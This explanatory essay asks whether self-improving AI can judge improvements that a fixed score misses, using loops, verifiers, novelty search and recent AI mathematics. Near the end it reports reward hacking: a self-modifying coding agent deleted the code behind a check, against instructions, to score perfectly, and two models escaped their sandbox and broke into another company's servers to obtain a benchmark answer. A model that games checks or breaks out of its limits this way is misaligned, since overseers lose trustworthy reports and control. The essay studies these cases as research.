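# Can a system judge novel improvements, or only optimise against a fixed objective?

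## What is the difference between judging an improvement and optimising for one?

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest under some rule. In most machine learning, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce a measured error. Judging an improvement is a broader activity. An editor can prefer the second draft of a chapter, or an engineer can accept a slower machine because it no longer overheats, without first writing down what would count as better.

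An AI system that improves itself needs a way to decide which of its changes to keep. If it can only optimise a number that people chose in advance, people still have to notice when that number leaves out something that matters. A system that could also recognise improvements the number doesn't measure might take over that task. Researchers disagree about whether this ability requires only more of the same kind of computation or depends on general understanding, meaning knowledge that applies across many domains, including to unfamiliar cases. They also disagree about what else general understanding involves.

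### The improvement loop

An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score, which a search then tries to raise. Candidates may be programs, proofs, molecules or model parameter settings. The objective is fixed if somebody sets the rule before the search starts and nothing the search finds can change it. Most scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people really want, as exam marks stand in for knowledge of a subject. A verifier is a procedure that checks a candidate against a stated requirement. Examples include proof checkers and test suites, which run a program on inputs with known right answers. Evaluator is the broadest term, covering whatever decides that one candidate is better than another, whether a formula, a verifier, a trained model or a person.

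The simplest search uses these parts as follows, with *x* for the current candidate and *f* for the objective function.

1. Propose a change to *x*, which gives a new candidate *x′*.
2. Compute *f(x′)*.
3. If *f(x′)* > *f(x)*, replace *x* with *x′*. Otherwise keep *x*.
4. Return to step 1.

The loop guarantees only that the current candidate's score, *f*, never falls. Let *u* measure what the people running the search want. The guarantee extends to *u* only if no change that raises *f* lowers *u*, and none of the four steps checks for that. The loop also makes the opposite error, because step 3 rejects changes that raise *u* but lower *f*. A proposer who understands the purpose can hold back changes that would only raise the score, but cannot make the loop keep a good change that lowers it.

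*Veritas* (2026) is a current example of the loop. It describes a harness, the software that surrounds a language model and directs its work, for producing verifiers of tasks that AI agents carry out. Before the loop began, the researchers split the tasks into sets for fitting, validation and testing. In each round, a model or one of the researchers proposed a single edit to the harness. A mechanical check rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, such as any that named a task or a benchmark. The researchers then ran the edited harness and kept the edit only if it improved agreement with the official labels on the validation tasks. They kept four edits in 32 rounds. The loop works even though the harness itself produces evaluators, because the official labels serve as an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers against which one can check a changing evaluator. An edit that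 improved the verifiers only in ways the labels do not record would have been discarded.

Suppose a company scores its sorting program by how many seconds it takes to sort a one-gigabyte test file. The current version, A, takes ten seconds. Version B takes seven, so the optimisation loop keeps it. Version C takes twelve because it reads and sorts the file in pieces, writes each sorted piece to disk and merges them at the end. This method lets C handle files far too large for the machine's memory, on which A and B crash. The loop discards C because it is slower than B on the test file.

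An engineer may accept all the timings and still call C the better program because it serves a purpose that the score leaves out, perhaps letting customers sort whatever files they have. C is a small example of a novel improvement, meaning a change that is better in a way the score wasn't designed to measure. The score may therefore stay the same or fall when such a change is made.

Once a person has explained why a change is better, a programmer can often build the explanation into a score. Here, the company should add a large file to the test, and software teams make repairs like this all the time. But somebody had to see that large files mattered before anyone could write the new test, and the dispute is about that earlier step. The new test would also miss other improvements. For example, a version D might keep records with equal keys in their original order, which matters to anyone who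 sorts a list by date and then by name. Adding a large file to the test would not give D any credit for this.

### Three questions that the debate merges

People arguing about whether a machine could make the engineer's judgement tend to conflate three questions: whether judging is a computation at all, whether the standard is fixed, and how much knowledge it takes to apply it.

Judging is a computation if some program would return the same verdicts as the judge. Anyone who thinks that brains obey computable physical laws will say that it is. For any finite list of cases, such a program trivially exists, because a lookup table of the verdicts is one. But filling in the table requires already having the verdicts. The existence of such a program doesn't show whether anyone can find one that gets cases outside the table right, or what information it would need.

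Whether the standard is fixed depends on the level considered. When the engineer adds a large file to the test, the score changes but the purpose stays the same. If the company later stops making sorting software and sells databases instead, that purpose changes too, perhaps to serve a more general one, such as staying in business. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) classifies kinds of self-improvement by which parts of an AI system each can change. Classic training changes only the model's parameters. In self-play, where a model sets its own tasks, the training data also change, but the objective stays fixed. In self-evaluation, where the model produces its own rewards, the objective can change too. In recursive self-improvement, where a system improves the system that makes the next improvements, everything can change, including the architecture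 and code, though Weston and Foerster describe this as a theoretical vision so far.

A system can adjust one objective while using a fixed one to decide which adjustments to keep. For example, a program might rewrite the reward formula used in training and keep each rewrite if the trained model then does better on a fixed benchmark. The claim that judging is a computation therefore cannot settle whether the standard is fixed, because a program can either hold *f* constant or rewrite it. If the source code of a program that rewrites *f* counts as a fixed standard, then a brain has one too, in the laws of physics, and the word "fixed" no longer distinguishes one system from another.

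How much a system must know to apply a standard doesn't depend on whether the standard changes. "Prefer the program that will cause its users the least trouble over the next five years" never needs to change, but applying it requires knowing who the users are, how fast their files will grow and what they do when a program crashes. "Fewer seconds on the test file" is also fixed, but applying it requires only a clock. A script that adds every input that crashed the program last week to the test changes the standard weekly without any understanding of what sorting is for. So revising its own tests doesn't by itself show that a system understands the task.

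### An argument from 2009

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that readers rebuild the program EURISKO. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, had presented the program as able to learn new heuristics, or rules of thumb. In a debate in the comments, a user called rwallace said that recursive self-improvement was imaginary and that belief in it confused properties of a program with properties of the world. Whether a change to a program is an improvement depends partly on the world in which the program will run, so on this view a program that only inspected itself could not tell its improvements from its bugs.

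Another commenter disagreed, writing that the environments people encounter are a small and very regular subset of all possible ones, so success on a few tasks predicts success on many others, and a program can measure its success on tasks. More generally, the commenter argued that intelligence "isn't magical", and that if people have any way to tell whether a change is a bug or an improvement, an AI can run an algorithm that does the same. The commenter also suggested that an AI could write its successor, test it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), and only then shut itself down and start the new version.

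rwallace replied that people do not tell bugs from improvements by armchair thought. They try things. Trial in a sealed-off environment seemed to rwallace a promising method for many purposes, but not for this one, because of what the trial would have to measure. The main ability for which one tests version N+1 is the ability to create version N+2. Creating N+2 includes testing it, which means finding out whether N+2 can create N+3, and so on without end.

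The answer in the thread was that abilities are correlated, so nobody needs the whole series. Version N can give version N+1 other programming tasks that N finds difficult but whose solutions it can check. If N+1 does them well, N has reason to trust it with the next version. Another comment compared this to ordinary induction, in which each test improves a model of the thing being tested, and the model then predicts the results of tests not yet run.

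The two sides largely agree that judging is a computation, and rwallace's objection is compatible with that. Saying that an algorithm exists doesn't specify what it takes as input. If people find out whether a change is good by using the program for a year, the matching algorithm also uses the program for a year. rwallace's point about trial is therefore about how one comes to know that a change is good.

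The regress ends, however, if some version does ordinary work as well as building its successor. People can then score that work, although this means judging the earlier versions late. Testing versions on other programming tasks would allow an earlier judgement, but performance on those tasks is a proxy. It is useful only as long as skill at tasks that N can check predicts skill at building successors. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the thread contains arguments about it but no measurements.

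Later in the thread, rwallace allowed that where someone can write a formal specification, as for an indexing algorithm, people can look for faster versions and prove that each still meets it. But rwallace argued that nobody could formally specify an intuitive user interface, and that no program could design one by introspection, because what makes an interface intuitive depends on people outside the program. The other side replied that nobody had asked for introspection, and that an AI could learn from its environment. The argument had moved from whether an algorithm exists to how much a program would have to learn about people before it could tell a good interface from a bad one, which is closer to the real difficulty.

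### What researchers use in place of a person

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026. It defines a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The process is called bounded self-refinement if the evaluator is fixed and external, and open-ended recursive self-improvement if the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement.

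Some of that may come from what researchers agree to count. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of self-improving systems. To be included, a system must use evidence from its own runs to produce a modification, aim the modification at its own data, harness or weights, continue from the modified version, and report a quantitative result on a named benchmark. The last condition is sensible for a census, but it excludes any system whose only improvements are ones that no benchmark measures.

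Chen and colleagues rank the available evaluators by how far one can trust them. They put formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, at the top, and reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees this strong. A loop that uses one can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement, but the guarantee covers only the stated requirement. If the requirement is that a program puts any list in order, given enough memory, the sorting programs A, B and C would all pass, so the result would give no reason to choose among them.

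Execution feedback, such as test results, compiler output and benchmark scores, ranks below these. It is reliable but incomplete, because a wrong program can pass every test someone thought to write. The running time on the company's test file belongs at this level.

Learned judges rank lower again. They include reward models, which researchers train to score a system's outputs, and language models that grade on request. Given a description of C, such a judge could flag the large files, which a stopwatch cannot do. But its verdicts are only as good as its competence, and a search that optimises against them can exploit its mistakes.

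Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in an answer or the agreement among its repeated attempts, are at the bottom. They take the fewest resources to produce and are the easiest to game. As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside check. Informational change between rounds fell by 55 per cent as the models kept rewording what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to increase it again.

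The higher levels of this ranking are more trustworthy, but people use the lower ones because they cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker, for example, cannot determine whether a research question is worth asking. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator ranks high, though they offer this as a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law. They add that the ranking applies to signals for a target that someone has already chosen. A team could use every level of it to develop a faster sorting program without asking whether customers needed more speed.

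In their account, building a self-improvement loop always amounts to claiming that some signal can substitute for human judgement, and the loop can be no better than that substitute. In the sorting example, the signal is the time taken to sort one file, and it replaces the judgement of an engineer who knows what customers will want to sort next year.

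## How much novelty can search against a fixed test produce?

A stopwatch measures only time, but it can still confirm that a program is faster when nobody expected its method to work. Similarly, in much of the most surprising work by AI systems since 2023, a system used a method that experts had not considered to pass a test that people had set in advance.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

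Suppose we want to know whether some of the eight numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 52, 66 and 79 add up to exactly 149. We might have to try all 255 possible selections to find out, but we can confirm that 14, 31, 38 and 66 work with three additions. Each extra number roughly doubles the possible selections, so a list of sixty has more than a billion billion, while checking a proposed answer never takes more than 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody has found one that is quick for every list.

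A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a program can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in late November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that month. Researchers have regarded the analogue as a warm-up for the main question since the late 1970s.

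Mathematical proofs fit the same pattern. A program can confirm that every line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This takes about as long for a proof that someone found in a week as for one of the same length that took a century. The check uses only the statement and the finished proof, so a simple verifier can certify a solution that nobody foresaw.

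Some questions have no such check. If no selection from a list of sixty numbers adds up to the target, there may be no short proof of it. The same is often true of a claim that a solution is the best possible. No quick computation can confirm that customers will still be happy with a sorting program in five years.

### Evolving programs against a scorer

Google DeepMind has built two well-known systems that rely on checks that take little computation. In the earlier one, FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrote one short function and a program scored each version. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes using FunSearch to look for cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions,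 where the largest known before had 496.

Its successor, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) described in *AlphaEvolve*, can rewrite whole files of code. A run goes as follows.

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version and returns one or more numbers.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
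3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes edits to the code.
4. The scorer runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first so that poor versions drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

The simple loop described at the start keeps one candidate and discards anything that scores lower. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, including some weaker ones that differ from the leaders, because a later edit may turn an unpromising idea into a good one. The user's scoring function still determines what counts as a success at the end.

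The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method at two levels handles the four-by-four case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It evolved a program that searches for such procedures numerically, rather than writing the 48 products directly, and programs scored higher if they reached a lower count. Anyone can verify the answer by expanding the products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

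The saving compounds, because the entries of a four-by-four matrix can themselves be blocks of a larger one. Applied repeatedly to *n*-by-*n* matrices, the 49-product method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.807. With 48 products, the exponent is about 2.792. Theorists had already reached about 2.37 by methods too cumbersome for practical use, and in October 2026 an OpenAI model got the exponent down to 9/4. In November, OpenAI also proved that no method can do better, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A search that scores procedures by their number of multiplications could not have established the bound, because failing to find a better procedure doesn't prove that none exists. Establishing it required a proof, which has to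 be checked by a different test.

### The Unique Games proof

The lower bound followed a much larger release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

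One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints from there. The conjecture is that, for large enough *k*, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) to tell puzzles where the best assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles where every assignment fails nearly all of them. It follows that for a wide range of optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is also NP-hard.

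The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent on the evening of the release. In one, she describes the proof as inventing "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code turns a small piece of information into a long and highly redundant string. A noise test compares the string at two positions, one a slightly disturbed version of the other, to check whether the string is close to a valid one. Much earlier work on such problems used the long code, which lists the value of every possible yes-or-no function on the encoded item, or a compressed relative called the short code. Moshkovitz noted that the new code was neither, and compared it to something alien. She still thought there might be a proof using a different code that she considered natural.

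A specialist with decades of experience found the central idea of the proof foreign, but Lean verified the proof. This case is evidence against the view that search against a fixed test can only rearrange what its designers had in mind.

The novelty is in the method, though, because OpenAI's model was meeting a standard that Khot had written down 24 years earlier. In the sorting example, its result is like a version B that beats the old time by a method no programmer would have thought of, rather than version C, whose merit the test didn't measure.

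### What the proof checker left to people

A Lean certificate is very valuable because it establishes that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of its results, but not all. The three manuscripts it had withdrawn by the time thezvi wrote came from a cluster without Lean versions.

People made the judgements about importance and originality. Most had done so long before the search began, when they decided which open problems deserved to be famous, so verdicts could come fast. One of the October results greatly narrows the region where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, could lie. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human author would have received an instant Fields Medal for it. Kontorovich didn't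 need to work out whether the question mattered. If the model had proved something equally deep about a question that nobody had asked, Lean would have certified it in the same way, but it might have taken years for anyone to notice.

A certificate also does not show why a theorem is true. Aaronson observed the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what one component of the proof achieves, and Astra assembled one from claims throughout the paper. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released in November, is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent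 mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers by the next day, and predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for insight into how it works.

Some mathematicians think this gets their field's priorities wrong. After OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluid motion in September, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times. On that view, a proof always mattered partly as evidence that somebody understood the subject. It used to be good evidence, because people rarely found a proof without that understanding.

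The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't explain the result or say what to try next. For the 2027 meeting, the committee therefore allows each author at most five submissions, posts all submissions publicly and no longer hides authors' names from reviewers. Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but the committee expects them to disclose how.

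Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a correct proof of an important theorem can be rejected. STOC has listed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two meetings. The committee had expected about 1,200 to 1,600. The video is only a proxy for understanding, and a determined author could rehearse one with an AI tutor, although the author might learn something by doing so.

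### Research with the metric set in advance

Mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic checking. Anthropic has also tried fixed metrics on AI research, where the objects of study are programs and trained models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the simplest case, a speed test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude, the company's language model, receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

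The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because the starting code, the checks and the timing stayed the same for a year. Over that year the result grew about seventeenfold because the system proposing the changes improved, though some of the growth may come from more attempts rather than better ones.

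A second project was closer to ordinary research. It addressed weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters to anyone who expects people to have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic gave the problem to a group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

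(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80, closing 97 per cent of the gap would mean reaching 79.4 per cent accuracy, and closing 23 per cent would mean 64.6.

The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers, working for about a week, closed roughly 23 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents' discovery was partly a way to do well in the setting that the rubric measured.

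### Judgement inside the search

Even with a fixed test and plenty of computing power, producing novelty usually requires judgement, because something has to choose what to try before the test is applied.

A rough calculation shows how much those choices matter. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, each step offers ten plausible moves of which only one leads to a proof, and the checker checks only the finished proof. Random choice then succeeds once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. A proposer that picks the right move 95 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 170 attempts, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in more than a third of them. These numbers are only illustrative, because real proofs have many possible routes and a mathematician can back out of a dead end. Lean can also check each intermediate result as soon as it is complete, but it cannot establish that the result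 is worth having.

Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with various parts removed. Its results on matrix multiplication got worse when they used only a small language model and kept the same scorer, and also when they switched off the evolution, so that the model always started from the original program. Both the proposals and the selection were therefore contributing. In OpenAI's mathematical work, thezvi notes that the model's reasoning traces show it spent much of its effort on verification, so much of the filtering took place inside the model, before any proof reached Lean.

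A system's ability to judge intermediate steps does not show that judgement differs in kind from optimisation, because training against a fixed test may have produced that ability. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and learned from only the rules and the result of each game, without seeing any human games. It learned to estimate who would win from positions in the middle of a game, an intermediate judgement that the final score does not supply. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

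Results from language models are harder to interpret, because developers train the models on an enormous amount of human writing before training them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That writing includes mathematicians' explanations of which approaches look promising and why. When such a model picks a fruitful lemma, its success might come from the checkable problems, the mathematicians' writing or both. The existing results are compatible both with the view that judgement is more of the same computation and with the view that it takes broad knowledge. Researchers who hold the first view can cite AlphaGo Zero, but those who hold the second can answer that Go is a closed world with a perfect scorer, and that no system has proved the Unique Games Conjecture from the rules of logic alone.

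### Where no checker is available

If the proposing model has acquired general judgement, that judgement should also help on tasks without a verifier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is not happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and point out that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks. In their CRUX project, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected.

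METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results consistent with this in November 2026. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Both findings show that a gap exists. Showing that it is growing would require measuring performance on both kinds of task at more than one date. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. The gap could also grow while performance on both kinds of task improves, if it improves faster on verifiable tasks.

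Anthropic has evidence that Claude is improving at tasks the company calls open-ended. On the hardest class of coding sessions, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. The company has also found that models are getting better at proposing the next step in an investigation. But another Claude model judged whether the coding sessions succeeded, and "open-ended" has a narrower meaning here than it does in research. In the company's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. Nobody had specified the method, but anyone could check whether the jobs had stopped crashing. There is no equivalent check for a research paper, because reviewers must decide whether the question was worth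 asking as well as whether the answer is right.

How much the gap limits AI research depends on how much of that research has a usable test. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems that are good only at meeting stated targets could still do most of the research, but people would have to choose the targets, as they did for the agents in the weak-to-strong project.

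## Why does a fixed test stop tracking progress?

A company that times its sorting program every night can stop making progress in three ways. Its search for a much faster program may stall because every route to one passes through slower versions. The search may find a way to reduce the measured time without improving the sorting. Or the program may get faster while something that nobody measures stays bad. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

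### Dead ends in a maze

Evolutionary algorithms search by making random changes to a population of candidates and breeding from the ones that score best. Researchers call an objective deceptive if following it tends to lead the search away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap. You have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out, even though pushing seems to trap them more firmly. The simple loop that keeps only improvements would reject that first step and stay trapped.

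Their main experiment used simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network that turned the readings into movement. The evolutionary algorithm altered these networks. The conventional score, called fitness, was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when its time ran out. A robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal therefore scored better than one that had started on the long way round.

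Novelty search replaces fitness with a reward for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its sparseness, the mean distance to the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(*x*, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was its final position, and dist was the squared distance between two positions. If *k* is 2, a robot that stops one unit from one earlier robot and two units from another scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while a robot that stops ten units from both scores 100. Behaviours whose sparseness exceeds a threshold enter the archive, so the score for reaching a corner falls once a few robots have reached it. The program still checks whether each robot has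 reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with novelty, with fitness and with scores assigned at random. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

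On the hard maze, a fitness score based on distance to the goal was no more useful than a random number. Even on the medium maze, fitness-based search needed about three times as many trials as novelty search. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for a search that directly rewarded distance walked.

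Lehman and Stanley argue much more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the intermediate steps, and the more likely the score is to mislead the search. They conclude that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Their 2015 book on the subject is *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

A score that measured distance along the corridors, instead of in a straight line, would have removed the dead ends. But whoever writes that score must already know the way through the maze, and in research nobody knows the way in advance.

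Novelty search also follows a fixed rule. The formula for its novelty score, ρ, stays the same throughout a run, although a position's score falls as robots visit the area. People also chose what would count as a behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley say that this measure "must be fitted to the domain". When they described each behaviour only by its fitness, so that all positions equally far from the goal counted as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did even worse when two outer walls were removed, because robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. Novelty search had worked so well in the original maze partly because robots there could do little that was new without learning to steer.

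The experiments therefore show that scoring closeness to a goal can be a bad way to reach it, but not that a search can work without a score. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

Their claim about ambition also looks too broad after October 2026. The Unique Games Conjecture was a very ambitious target, and OpenAI's model proved it when asked to. A score can mislead a search only if the search follows it step by step. The proof checker gives no credit for a nearly correct proof, so it could not have led the model into a dead end, and the model must have chosen its intermediate steps in some other way.

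### A coding agent that keeps its weaker ancestors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same idea to a program that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical design for an AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, made of tools and instructions around a language model whose parameters never change, and repeats these steps:

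1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent and having many offspring makes it less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from the benchmark, and the share it solves is its score.
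5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so the simple loop would have discarded them.

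The researchers also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row exaggerates the case against following the score, because without an archive the system always builds on its most recent working agent and cannot undo a bad change. The version that always chooses the best agent is a fairer test of whether it helps to explore from weaker ones. It finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench and eight points behind on Polyglot, where the gap amounts to four tasks out of fifty. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per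 cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the one in the maze.

The third row bears on the 2009 LessWrong argument about whether skill at checkable tasks predicts skill at building successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does. When the first agent made all the changes, only 32.5 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent when improved agents made them. The thread had no measurement of this kind, and this one supports the people who replied to rwallace. But it comes from an easy case, because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task.

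The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects parents or what goes into the archive, and the benchmark is also fixed. So it escapes some dead ends by following a fixed rule that allows low scores for a while.

### Proxies that a search can exploit

Tolerating low scores does not help when the high ones are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used their system to fix a fault in the language model. After a very long input, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call with made-up results instead of running the tool. The researchers had the software add special markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the tool call was fake, and the agent lost points.

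One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check found nothing. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that agents bypassed the check in ways like this more often when the code was visible.

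Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what people meant it to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. EURISKO, the program that the LessWrong post proposed to rebuild, had this problem around 1983. It gave its highest rating to H59, a heuristic whose only effect was to get credited for the successes of other heuristics. The programmers had to move part of the code to a place that the heuristics couldn't alter. GenProg, a program that repairs bugs by evolution, shortened a list when its task was to stop the list from containing sorting errors. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were being tested without their usual guardrails escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to get the solution to a benchmark problem.

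Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a precise form. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) be the total reward that π earns on average under the proxy, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) the total under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

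*J*<sub>1</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>1</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>2</sub>(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Policy π cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Policy π′ cleans only the attic, which earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward by 1 but lowers the value to the owner by 1, so the pair of reward functions (the proxy and the owner's) is hackable.

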